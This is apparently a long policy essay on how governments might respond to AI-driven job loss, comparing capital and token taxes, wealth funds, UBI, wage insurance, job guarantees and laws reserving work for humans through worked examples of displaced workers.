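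Suppose a clerk earns 20,000 dollars, a nurse earns 60,000, and an owner gets 20,000 in wages and 200,000 from capital. Giving each of them 30,000 costs 90,000. The table shows what each person ends up with, in thousands of dollars, under different ways of paying for it.

| Source of the 90,000 | Clerk | Nurse | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment at all | 20 | 60 | 220 |
| Money from outside the economy | 50 | 90 | 250 |
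| A charge of 30,000 on each person | 20 | 60 | 220 |
| A 90% tax on wages | 32 | 36 | 232 |
| A 30% tax on all income | 44 | 72 | 184 |
| A 45% tax on income from capital | 50 | 90 | 160 |

When the money comes from outside, the owner is still 200,000 dollars ahead of the clerk, but has five times the clerk's income instead of eleven. The finding that inequality does not change therefore holds exactly only for gaps in dollars. Growiec and colleagues themselves define their measure relative to average income, and on that definition a payment from outside would narrow the spread by raising the average. But no government has money from outside, and the other rows show that the same payment can help or hurt the same person depending on who funds it. With the wage tax, the nurse pays for both the clerk and the owner. That row is extreme, since hardly anyone would work for a tenth of their pay,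 but a UBI financed in the usual way, mainly by taxes on labour, would also take money from people who still have jobs while sparing the owners of the machines.

The payment also has to grow with the economy. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year and the payment stayed at 12,000 dollars, its cost would fall from a tenth of national output to under 4 per cent in ten years. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the payment to income from capital, and expect owners of capital to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

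### What to tax

If income is moving towards capital, capital is the obvious thing to tax. A general tax on capital income covers income from data centres, robots, shares and any other asset, so officials need not decide what counts as AI. But capital can move abroad, and taxing it discourages investment. Growiec and colleagues think that heavy taxes on capital would often need agreement between countries.

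Other proposals target AI itself. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list senators' plans, such as Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and note that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They see a practical case for such taxes because companies already know how to file them, tax offices can already audit them, and the Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) describes a plan for the companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a trust fund for workers.

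Faivre and Cen also explain why a tax on AI is hard to design. Officials would have to separate AI from other computing, and it is unclear whether the electricity used for an ordinary web search would count as AI use. Companies could move their computing somewhere with lower taxes. An AI company could also raise its prices to cover the tax, so that customers such as a two-person accounting practice would bear the cost instead of its shareholders.

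A token tax charges for the units of text that AI systems process. Representatives have proposed one to fund public jobs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to reduce inequality only temporarily. AI software costs almost nothing to copy, but each copy needs chips to run. As the software becomes abundant, its share of national income falls towards zero, and the income goes to the owners of chips and robots. A tax on the price of AI services would then raise little. This prediction depends on competition driving down the price of the best models, which a few dominant companies might prevent. It also depends on the type of tax, since a fixed charge per token would raise more as people used more tokens.

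Land cannot leave the country, which makes it attractive to tax. But natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of national income, so even a tax that took all of that income would pay for only about half of a 12,000-dollar UBI. Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on consumption during the transition, because these discourage investment less than taxes on capital do. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of it unless the government refunds them.

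Growiec and colleagues also describe a scheme in which governments limit the total number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them and share the proceeds equally. This amounts to a capital tax that funds a UBI, but it is harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

Countries without AI companies of their own have a further problem. If a bank in Manila replaces its analysts with American software, Filipino workers lose the wages and the profits go to California. Under Growiec and colleagues' model, inequality among Filipinos could fall because none of them receive the profits, even though Filipinos would be poorer. Their government could tax sales of the software within the country, but it could not tax the company's worldwide profits.

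### Public wealth funds and capital grants

A government can also give people a claim on capital before the profits arrive, instead of taxing the profits afterwards. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital, and consider it and a UBI paid from capital taxes the most promising ways to reduce inequality once machines can do all the work. Payments from universal basic capital rise with profits, without a yearly vote to raise them.

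Wealth funds of this kind already exist. Norway has invested its oil revenue in a fund worth around 2 trillion dollars and spends part of the return on public services. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its own oil fund, usually between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars. Proposals for AI would build the fund from company shares instead of oil revenue. Sanders's tax would seed such a fund, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an American Equity Fund. The economist Mark Garman suggests that large firms hand over part of their stock in proportion to their sales in the country, so moving abroad would not reduce what they owe.

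A fund's dividend would be small at first. If AI companies were worth 10 trillion dollars and the public owned a fifth of them, a yearly return of 4 per cent would give each American adult about 308 dollars. To pay each adult 12,000 dollars a year, the fund would need 78 trillion dollars, more than the American stock market was worth at the end of 2025.

But the dividend grows when people need it. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but most people still have their jobs. If AI replaces most workers, the companies might be worth ten times as much, and the same one-fifth stake would pay about 3,080 dollars a year. Korinek and Lockwood value this insurance because no one knows which outcome to expect. It works only if the public gets the shares for free or buys them before their price reflects the gains from AI.

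The fund must also hold shares in the companies that end up with the profits. If the profits go to chip makers or electricity companies, a fund full of software companies will miss them. A fund that holds shares in every large company doesn't have to predict which ones will profit.

A universal capital grant gives each person a lump sum to own outright. American law now provides 1,000 dollars, invested in a fund of company shares, for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. If the shares grow by 5 per cent a year after inflation, each child will have about 2,400 dollars at 18. This will not help anyone whom AI displaces before the 2040s. A grant large enough to matter would also raise the question of whether people should be allowed to sell their holdings. Growiec and colleagues argue that they should not, because those who need cash would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.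 But people who can't sell their shares, or borrow against them to open a shop, own little more than a right to a payment.

The table below compares the four instruments, assuming that 500,000 people like the accountant lose their jobs each year and that the wage insurance works on the 2001 terms.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | Yearly cost | Accountant's first two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
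| Unemployment insurance, 26 weeks | Employers, and the federal government for extensions | People who lost a job and are looking for one | $13 billion | $26,000 |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | People who take a lower-paid job | $10 billion | $20,000, on top of new wages |
| UBI of $12,000 | Depends on the tax | Every adult | $3.12 trillion | $24,000 |
| Fund owning a fifth of AI companies | Those companies' shareholders | Every adult | $2 trillion in shares, once | About $600 |

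The two kinds of insurance pay a displaced worker about as much as a UBI would, at a tiny fraction of the total cost. The low cost depends on displacement being rare and temporary. If half of all workers lost their jobs for good, insurance would have to pay out for decades. It would become a basic income for people who once had good salaries, while people who had never had a job would get nothing.

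### Depending on whoever controls the machines

These policies give people money, but most leave someone else in control of the machines. Some people who accept the distribution account think this lack of control is the greater danger. Anthropic, which makes AI systems, wrote in a June 2026 policy framework that the central challenge is to make sure the gains are widely shared. These critics care just as much about whether the recipients could do anything if the sharing stopped.

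L Rudolf L's 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, starts from the observation that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Investors can't easily tell who will be a brilliant engineer, the best people are few, and many of them want things other than money, so skilled founders without capital can beat rich companies. Once AI can replace talented people's labour, an owner of capital can buy as many copies of the best worker as there are chips to run them. People without capital then lose their main way of moving up, and the ranking by wealth at that point may become close to permanent.

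The essay extends this to governments. Industrial states needed workers and soldiers, so they had selfish reasons to educate their citizens and keep them healthy. A state that neglected its people fell behind its rivals. A state whose income comes from machines could neglect its people without falling behind. It might still pay them a comfortable basic income, but the payment would depend on goodwill or habit, and people could no longer threaten to stop working if it shrank.

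Alaska's dividend shows how this can happen on a small scale. The state's constitution protects the oil fund's capital but not the payment to residents. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. At the next election voters chose Mike Dunleavy, who had promised larger dividends, but legislators have mostly paid less than the old formula would have given. Residents have kept a dividend for more than 40 years without withholding labour, but they have not been able to control its size.

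Those who think states could still share the gains can point to pensioners. Retired people have no labour to withdraw, yet they receive some of the largest transfers in every rich country, and politicians are afraid to cut them because pensioners vote. The transfers workers need may also become easier to fund, since an eighth of capital income was enough to compensate workers fully in the earlier example, and that fraction falls as the economy grows. Norway also supports their view, because oil made the state less dependent on its citizens' work and it still spends the money on them.

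These examples show that sharing is possible and what it depends on. Norway was a stable democracy with strong unions before it found oil, whereas Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when its oil wealth arrived, and most of its people stayed poor. Pensioners rely on a much larger number of workers who pay for them and expect to be pensioners themselves. If almost nobody worked, votes would be the only protection left, and they protect people only while elections still bind the machines' owners. The essay's claim about incentives seems right to this extent, but it doesn't follow that states will stop sharing, since governments do many things that no economic rival forces them to do.

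Share ownership is the most popular of the three alternatives that critics of transfers propose. A shareholder has a legal right to dividends and a vote at company meetings, and a government finds it harder to confiscate property than to trim a benefit. This advantage shrinks if the government holds the shares on everyone's behalf, because officials then cast the votes and legislators set the dividend, as in Alaska. It also shrinks if each person holds too few shares to influence a vote. The policy protects people best when they hold shares directly and in large amounts, which is also the most expensive way to do it.

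Others would give people access to AI itself. In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman suggested that everyone might receive a slice of a future system's computing power, to use, sell or give away. If Growiec and colleagues are right that income will move towards chips, a slice would hold its value better than a fixed sum of cash. A displaced programmer could use hers to build a product without an employer. But companies would have far more computing power and could probably build the same product sooner, so most people might do best to sell their slices, which would make the policy a cash payment for them. Recipients would also depend on the company that ran the data centre.

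The last alternative is to increase workers' bargaining power. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who seek help also come into contact with a union. Denmark, Sweden and Finland have long linked unemployment funds to unions, and more than half of their workers belong to a union, against about a tenth in the United States. The link probably explains part of that difference. In Sweden, many members left their unions after the government raised the funds' fees in 2007.

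Unions may be useful while employers still need most knowledge workers, as they do today. A union of programmers or paralegals could demand shares in the company, or a say in how it uses AI, and strike if the company refused. Workers could then keep the shares after they lost the power to strike. Unions can't solve the problem in the form the 2024 essay describes, because a strike achieves nothing once employers no longer need the strikers.

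## Policies that follow from the status account

People who hold the status account want governments to go beyond replacing lost income by keeping people in work, creating new work for them, or honouring their unpaid work. Which policy is best depends on what people have lost.

A government can protect one group's rank only by lowering another's, though it can make the lower ranks less unpleasant. It can do almost nothing to preserve human specialness. Most of the policies therefore aim to ensure that people are needed and recognized.

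| Policy | Rank | Being needed | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded service jobs | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Job guarantee | Little, since anyone can have one | If the work is useful | Probably |
| AI tools that create new tasks | Yes, for those who learn them | Yes | Yes |
| Work reserved for people | Yes, for those already in it | Mainly because the law requires it | Partly |
| Pay for care and volunteering | Little | Carers already are | If the neighbours agree |
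| Shorter working week | Keeps the present order | Spreads it among more people | Yes |
| Union-run benefits and training | Little | No | Yes |

### Twenty million service jobs

Gene Sperling ran the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, under Presidents Clinton and Obama. His essay in Democracy Journal contains the fullest plan of this kind. He wants the goal of policy to be "economic dignity", which he defines as people being able to support a family and be present for its important moments, having a real chance to pursue purpose and potential, and not having to accept humiliation at work. He rejects a UBI.

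His first objection is that equal payments don't give people the purpose and company they get from work, and leave undone much work that others badly need. He also thinks a UBI is universal in the wrong way. He would guarantee everyone a minimum, such as affordable care for a sick parent, and spend most on those furthest below it. Finally, equal payments don't concentrate help on people who lose their jobs to a sudden change, whose lives can fall apart even while national employment grows.

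A defender of the distribution account could accept the second and third objections, because both concern who needs the money most, and insurance would meet them. Only the first depends on the status account, and it is the one on which Sperling would spend the most. He suggests that the government could fund or part-fund 20 million service jobs:

20 million × $75,000 = $1.5 trillion a year

He would add a 10,000-dollar allowance for working families with young children, 10,000 dollars in wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people a year. He estimates that the whole package would cost roughly a trillion dollars less than a UBI, or about 2 to 2.6 trillion, since the UBI plans he mentions cost between 3 and 3.6 trillion. The 75,000 dollars is also a cost, and the worker would earn 50,000 of it if a third paid for health insurance, supervision and premises.

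Sperling calls these "double dignity" jobs because they give dignity to the worker and to the person the worker helps. His examples come from fields with shortages. The United States has about 1.5 million skilled support workers for the 8 to 16 million people with conditions such as autism and cerebral palsy, and one school psychologist for every 1,127 pupils.

But the shortages differ greatly in size. American public schools have about 50 million pupils, so providing a psychologist for every 500 would take only about 56,000 more people. One counsellor for every 50 pupils, which Sperling says is normal in elite private schools, would take a million. Most of the 20 million would have to look after small children or people who are old, ill or disabled.

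A displaced lawyer may not feel that such work restores her status, because it ranks lower than law and does not use what she spent 20 years learning. Sperling concedes much of this. He rejects a "coder-to-care worker" vision in which every displaced worker can or wants to make that move, and suggests that some would benefit because a spouse got one of the jobs. For displaced workers themselves, he relies mainly on wage insurance, apprenticeships and training that ends in a job.

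His service jobs would therefore replace lost work nationally, though often for different people from those who lost it. They would help a 22-year-old who cannot find a first job as an analyst, but they would not resolve the lawyer's complaint.

Sperling has since broadened the goal. In *On AI* (2026), he wants politicians to name full employment as the aim if AI destroys many jobs. He complains that the "AI dividend" plans now gaining support repeat UBI's mistake of paying everyone equally, whether or not they have work.

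### A right to a job

Under Sperling's plan the government decides how many jobs to fund, whereas under a job guarantee the number depends on how many people ask for one. In September 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a resolution calling for such a guarantee. According to her *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), every adult would have an enforceable legal right to a good job. The federal government would pay, and local communities would run the programme. The work would include caring for children and old people, building transit systems and protecting the environment.

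Pressley argues mainly from unemployment among Black Americans and from the history of the civil rights movement. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) links the proposal to AI and reports that the jobs would pay at least 25 dollars an hour. For a full-time worker, that is

$25 × 2,080 hours = $52,000 a year

The accountant who used to earn 80,000 would get 65 per cent of her old salary. A clerk on 40,000 would get 30 per cent more, so he might leave a private job for a guaranteed one even if his job were safe from automation. Pressley counts this as an advantage, because employers would have to raise wages to keep their staff. But the programme could also end up employing far more people than were unemployed. An earlier version of the resolution, *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024),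 cites an estimate that 24 per cent of full-time workers earned less than 15 dollars an hour. Wages alone would cost 52 billion dollars a year for each million people who moved to a guaranteed job.

The resolution would only express the House's opinion, so passing it would not employ anyone. Senator Cory Booker's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation* describes a bill that would test a job guarantee in up to 15 communities with high unemployment. The House version, the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to committee in February. Like the programme in Marienthal, such a pilot would provide little evidence about professionals, who mostly live elsewhere. Sperling expects the workers AI displaces to be scattered, with more of them in prosperous technology centres such as Boston.

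Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). A new Work Protection Administration would use the money for grants to create jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. The tax rate would rise with the unemployment rate, so the programme could grow as people needed it. But if AI mostly pushes people into worse jobs, the unemployment rate would not show it and the tax rate would not rise.

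### Make-work

Critics of created jobs call them make-work, meaning tasks invented to keep people busy. A job guarantee creates a gardening job only if the town would not have hired a gardener anyway, and in that case both the gardener and the neighbours may suspect that the gardening isn't worth doing.

Sperling answers with the example of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Its workers built parks and took travelling libraries to rural areas, and people could see that they had lacked both. Private employers leave plenty of useful work undone, such as caring for people with dementia, because nobody can pay for it. Evidence from Marienthal also supports Sperling, since people in guaranteed jobs there reported more recognition and a stronger sense of collective purpose.

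The objection is harder to answer when it concerns rank. A job ranks highly partly because most people who want it can't get it, but a job guarantee has to accept everyone who applies. The accountant's neighbours might respect her for working, but they would learn nothing from her job about what she is good at. A qualification might help a little, because another employer can check it. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton praises Kelly's bill for funding paid work "that carries a credential".

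The 2024 resolution contains a better idea for knowledge workers. It lists scientific, artistic and cultural work among the jobs a job guarantee could provide, on the model of the New Deal's Federal Art Project, with the results open to everyone. A historian could write history, and an economist could study the local bus service. But AI can increasingly do this work too. A historian who knows that a machine could have written the same report in an hour is in the same position as Gans's hospital translator, except that the state employs her.

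### Building AI that makes workers more valuable

Fewer people would need jobs created for them if AI made their existing skills worth more. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate the idea with three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics.

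One tool tells an untrained person with a screwdriver what to do. Planes still need repairs, but airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training, so wages fall. A second tool helps trained mechanics diagnose rarer and harder faults, which makes them better at their job but also lets novices compete with veterans. A third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field with hardly any existing workers, so they gain at nobody else's expense.

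On this basis, Acemoglu and colleagues regard only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Even a tool that makes people faster can lower their pay if the price of what they produce falls far enough. They use the same reasoning to explain why Hollywood's screenwriters accepted word processors but went on strike over AI in 2023. A word processor saves a writer time, while AI threatens to lower the market value of the ability to craft a story.

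These distinctions fit the status account well. The mechanic who follows the first tool's instructions may keep his job, and even his wage under an old contract, but the airline no longer needs him in particular. The mechanic who moves to working on spacecraft gets higher pay and rank and does something others need.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies don't build more tools of this kind partly because a firm can profit from automation that lowers output. Suppose a team's work brings in $1,000,000, of which the team is paid $600,000 because the firm can't manage without it. With software and lower-paid staff, the work brings in only $900,000 but costs $400,000. The owners gain $100,000 even though output falls by $100,000. Developers build what these firms want, and many developers are committed anyway to making machines that outdo people at everything.

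The tax system also favours replacing workers with software. Sperling cites an estimate that the United States taxes labour at about 26 per cent and software and equipment at about 5 per cent. Simplifying a little, an accountant on 80,000 would cost her employer 100,800 including tax, and software priced at 90,000 would cost 94,500. The firm would buy the software even though it costs more before tax. If both rates were 15 per cent, the accountant would cost 92,000 and the software 103,500, and she would keep her job.

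Acemoglu and colleagues propose making the two rates equal. They would also use the government's power as a customer, since public insurance pays 43 per cent of American health spending and taxpayers fund 92 per cent of school spending. For example, Medicare could pay for treatment by nurses who use AI to take on work that only doctors used to do.

Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, finds this programme paradoxical because a tool that spreads expertise makes that expertise less scarce, and so usually less valuable. Universal schooling lowered the pay of people who could read and write in the same way, yet nobody calls schooling anti-worker. He also complains that the proposed policies are ones economists already liked, with no clear connection to a market failure.

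His comparison with schooling is a good one and should worry supporters of the status account. Scribes lost rank when everyone learned to write, and it would have been absurd to keep people illiterate to protect the scribes. His other complaint is less convincing, partly because of his own model of the translator. In that model, a developer does not compensate workers in clinics that never buy the machine for the meaning its invention takes from them. This market failure could justify taxing some inventions, although it is hard to imagine how an official would measure the loss.

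A larger doubt is whether experts will still be needed to work with AI. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI would usually do better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because people can't trust it to act alone when the stakes are high. That assumption is already less safe. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what 35 people did at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when he ran it.

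For those ten, AI would be thoroughly pro-worker. The other 25 include recent graduates, who learn to advise governments by doing the work that AI can now do. Furman distinguishes whether AI could replace such people from whether it should. A government office can decide to keep its trainees anyway, but a private firm that did so would have higher costs than competitors that didn't.

### Work reserved for people

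Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies on AI and work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. The strongest brake is a law requiring a person to do certain work, and several governments have passed such laws.

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to have decisions with legal or similarly serious effects made about them solely by a machine. A bank that lets software reject loans may therefore have to offer the applicant a human review. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in 2025, lets insurers refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another qualified health professional makes the decision. Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from providing therapy, although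 licensed therapists may use it for administrative and supporting tasks.

Legislators justified these laws mainly as protection for patients and applicants, but Illinois's regulator also said that the state's law would protect the jobs of qualified therapists. A therapist there keeps her pay, her colleagues and her professional rank. Whether she is still needed in the way that matters to her depends on her patients. Those who want a human therapist would have chosen one without the law, but those who would prefer a cheap chatbot at two in the morning need her only because the law leaves them no alternative, and she may know this.

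Laws that require only a human decision can also fail to preserve the work itself. A doctor with half a minute to approve each of a computer's recommendations keeps her title and salary but does little of the work. The Californian law could end up protecting that kind of job unless doctors get enough time to disagree.

Reserved work also costs other people money. Suppose the accountant prepares 400 tax returns a year at 200 dollars each, and software could do them for 10. A law that forbids the software costs her clients

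400 × ($200 − $10) = $76,000 a year

If the clients instead used the software and the state compensated her, the cost would be her compensating payment, which in the earlier example was 59,300 dollars if she valued the job's non-pay benefits modestly and 97,700 dollars if she valued them highly. On these figures, the law is cheaper than compensation only if she values those benefits highly. Under the law, her clients would also bear the whole cost, including those poorer than she is.

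Professions have long used such rules for their own benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more, although they can handle many of the diagnoses and treatments once left to doctors. Research generally finds that licensing raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to loosen licences so that paralegals and nurses with good tools can do more. This sets two groups of workers against each other, since it raises the paralegal's rank and lowers the lawyer's.

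The best reply is the moral limit on automation that Susskind describes. That limit may apply to sentencing a defendant, and perhaps to telling a family that treatment should stop, but it doesn't apply to preparing tax returns. It is also based on what the defendant is owed, so it would protect the judge's status only as a side effect.

### Paying for care and volunteering

Sperling notes that caring for a neighbour's disabled child counts as a job, but caring for one's own does not. He would consider tax relief, and pay in some cases, for serious unpaid care and exceptional community service, with standards for the work and checks against fraud. In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson made a broader proposal, a "participation income" for people who were working, studying, caring, volunteering, looking for a job or unable to work.

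Someone paid 25 dollars an hour to care for a relative for 15 hours a week would earn 19,500 dollars a year. Paying ten million such carers would cost 195 billion dollars a year, about a sixteenth of the cost of a 12,000-dollar UBI. The person a carer feeds and washes already needs her, so the policy doesn't have to make her needed. The payment would give her an income and an official statement that her work counts, which is close to what Sandel and Honneth mean by recognition.

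Tying income to contribution can punish people who have little to contribute. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that rich countries already know how to support people without work, through benefits, free education and guaranteed health care. According to the magazine's introduction to his essay, most Americans have no job at any given time, many because they are children, elderly or full-time carers.

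Exemptions can cover the obvious cases but not all of them. A man whose undiagnosed depression keeps him indoors cannot visit the housebound, for example. He might lose his participation income, and an official would have recorded that he doesn't contribute. A UBI would avoid this because it doesn't require people to contribute.

Sperling acknowledges that conservatives have used work requirements to denigrate poor people and bury them in paperwork, and that such rules ignore unpaid care. His case for a "compact of contribution" rests partly on public support. He reports that when Americans imagined a world in which machines did almost all paid work, they preferred, by two to one, aid based on some effort or contribution.

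One of his own examples weakens the case for a condition. More than 90 per cent of the 2021 expanded child tax credit went to working families, and he says that virtually all the parents and grandparents without an income were disabled or had heavy caring duties. A rule requiring some contribution would have wrongly excluded almost nobody, but it would also have saved very little, and every family would have had to fill in the forms.

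### A shorter week

John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by 2030. Sperling more modestly suggests that the law might move the standard week from 40 hours towards 32 if productivity rose by an unprecedented amount over several years. He is undecided because some workers would rather have 40 hours and more pay.

An employer who needs 4,000 hours of work a week can hire 100 people for 40 hours or 125 people for 32. If health insurance costs the employer 20,000 dollars per worker, the extra 25 workers add 500,000 dollars a year. Sperling would either separate insurance from employment or subsidise the extra cost. Pay is the bigger problem. An accountant who earns 80,000 dollars for a 40-hour week would earn 64,000 for 32 hours at the same hourly rate, and the employer would have to raise that rate by 25 per cent to keep her salary the same. Rising productivity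 might make the raise affordable, but workers with little bargaining power may not get it.

On the status account, a shorter working week for everyone is attractive because it singles nobody out, much as retirement is easier to bear when friends retire at the same time. People may also not need to work 40 hours a week to get the benefits of a job. Work that took only seven or eight hours a week raised the wellbeing of Rohingya refugees.

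A shorter week might even help the most competitive professionals. If lawyers work 60 hours a week to outrank each other and all of them cut back to 40, their ranking stays the same and each has 20 more free hours.

But sharing hours only helps while there are enough hours to share. If software cuts the 4,000 hours to 400, a hundred accountants would each have four hours a week. A law shortening everyone's week would also cut the hours of nurses, who are already in short supply. So a shorter week would help much more if AI makes most people somewhat more productive than if it removes all the work of a few occupations and little from the rest.

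### Insurance run by unions

Hertel-Fernandez's plan for unions to run unemployment benefits fits the distribution account because it would give workers more bargaining power. The status account could also justify the plan, depending on how the funds would operate.

A worker who lost her job could choose between the state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or a similar organisation that the government had certified. Her payroll contributions would go to the fund she chose, which would pay her benefits, match her with employers and arrange training. It could charge members extra for other services. Hertel-Fernandez reports a poll in which at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

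In an accountants' fund, the accountant would be a member rather than a claimant, as she is at the state's office. She would be among people who know what her experience is worth, and she could still belong after losing her job. That could replace some of the company and shared purpose that Jahoda thought people get from employment. A union could also give workers a say before they lose anything, which Chris, the software engineer who joined the police, seems to have lacked. Around 1950 a large American union federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, demanded power over "the manner in which technological change is introduced".

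An insurance fund for one profession works poorly if AI displaces the whole profession, because most members would claim benefits at once and few would still be paying in. Hertel-Fernandez would have states transfer enough money to cover the benefits, and would add federal subsidies. That keeps the fund solvent, but the union then mainly administers public money. Unions also represent their current members, so a union of accountants might well use its new influence to keep tax returns reserved for accountants.

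### Can a state confer esteem?

A government can give someone a salary, a licence and a title, but it can't make her neighbours admire her, and admiration given on government orders would not be worth having. Her neighbours may admire her less if they learn that a subsidy keeps her in work.

However, governments influence esteem indirectly. After states created pensions, retirement became a respectable way to live, but that took generations. A similar role for 40-year-olds might take just as long to earn respect.

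The Financial Times column *UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money* proposes a more modest aim. It argues that states should protect everyone's chance to have "a job of some kind", but should not protect any particular person's job from technology. It compares this to grants that help small businesses adapt their premises for disabled staff, which it considers worth paying for even when they cost more than they bring in. The columnist would switch off AI if the choice were between AI and plentiful jobs.

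The comparison helps answer the charge that subsidized jobs are make-work, since hardly anyone thinks less of a wheelchair user because a grant paid for the ramp. But the ramp lets her do work that somebody needs, whereas a subsidy that keeps a lawyer drafting contracts that software could draft equally well doesn't remove any obstacle to useful work.

The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards avoids the problem by focusing on lower-ranked jobs. In the Miami Herald's *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, she argues that people dread falling out of elite jobs because other American jobs are so bad. The top tenth of workers earn about $250,000 a year on average and everyone else about $45,000, a ratio of nearly six to one, compared with three to one in 1950. The lower-paid jobs are also less likely to come with sick pay or a pension, and their pay varies more from month to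 month. She would strengthen unions, raise minimum standards, and provide family leave and free childcare to everyone.

Her plan would reduce how far the lawyer falls, though it would not restore the lawyer's rank. It would also improve the lives of people who already do care work and never had the lawyer's standing to lose. It doesn't require anybody to change their opinion of care workers.

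## Where the two sets of policies conflict and how they can be combined

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are claims analysts at a health insurer, and each earns $80,000 a year for deciding which bills the insurer should pay. The insurer buys an AI model that can make these decisions and lays Ruth off. Daniel keeps his job and salary, but now only checks the model's decisions. Amy, a recent graduate, would have applied for a junior analyst job, but the insurer has stopped hiring juniors.

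| | Ruth (lost her job) | Daniel (checks the model) | Amy (no first job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the distribution account | Her salary | None | A salary she never had |
| What distribution policies offer | Unemployment and wage insurance | Only payments to everyone | Only payments to everyone |
| Further loss on the status account | Colleagues, rank, being needed | Being needed | The career she expected |
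| What status policies offer | A public job | A say in how the insurer uses AI | A public job with training |

Ruth is the easiest case, because both accounts agree that she has lost something and their remedies fit together. Unemployment benefit could support her while she looked for work. If she then took a guaranteed job at 52,000 dollars a year, wage insurance on the 2001 terms could add 10,000 a year for two years, bringing her income to 62,000.

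The two accounts differ most over Daniel. On the distribution account, he hasn't been harmed, because his income hasn't changed. On the status account, he has lost what Gans's hospital translator lost. Patients used to depend on his judgement, and now they would get much the same decision without him. His salary hasn't risen to make up for this, so he bears the whole loss. A job guarantee can't help him, because he already has a job.

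How much he has lost depends on what the checking involves. If the model settles the simple claims and passes him the disputed ones, his work becomes more expert, as accounting clerks' work did when computers arrived. If he has half a minute to approve each decision, almost anyone could replace him. The insurer would then have little reason to pay his successor 80,000 dollars, and the lower pay would be a harm under the distribution account too, though it would appear only a few years later.

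A defender of the distribution account could add that nobody owes Daniel interesting work, that plenty of people check things all day for half his salary, and that he is free to leave. This is a fair reply if he wants compensation, but a weaker one if he only wants the insurer to assign him the disputed claims, which might cost it very little.

Laws that require a human to make the decision, like California's on health insurance, could put more people in Daniel's position. Brookings reports that states with varied politics have passed similar laws.

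Amy has no former salary for an insurance scheme to replace. One way to describe her loss is "status discordance", which *Disappointed Expectations* (Kurer and van Staalduinen, 2022) defines as the difference between the status people expected in childhood and the status they reach as adults. By that definition, Amy can lose a great deal without ever having earned anything. A public job would give her a start, and she is young enough to build a career on it. She couldn't easily start in Daniel's job, because someone who has never decided a claim will struggle to spot a wrong decision. The insurer will struggle to replace Daniel for the same reason when he retires.

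### Conditions on the money

Many supporters of the status account want people to do something in return for public money. In a New York Times interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Greg Casar said, "I find a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic", because Americans want to contribute. Supporters of the distribution account answer that any condition will shut out some people who can't meet it. A single payment cannot satisfy both sides, because it can show that recipients have contributed only if people who haven't, including those who can't, go without it.

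A government could pay everyone a small unconditional sum and pay a full wage to those who work. The two policies conflict when the payments are large and stop once a person finds a job, as unemployment benefits do. Suppose Ruth received $60,000 a year while out of work. Taking a public job at $50,000 would reduce her income by $10,000 a year and take up much of her free time. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, she would take it only if she valued the job's non-pay benefits highly. Generous income replacement could therefore leave a government with public jobs that few people want. Wage insurance avoids this problem, which helps explain why Sperling and Litan both want it.

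### Everyone or the displaced

Each account supports some policies that cover everyone and others that cover only certain workers. The distribution account supports both a public wealth fund, which pays everyone, and unemployment insurance, which pays displaced workers. The status account supports both a job guarantee, which accepts anyone, and a law reserving claims decisions for humans, which protects only claims analysts.

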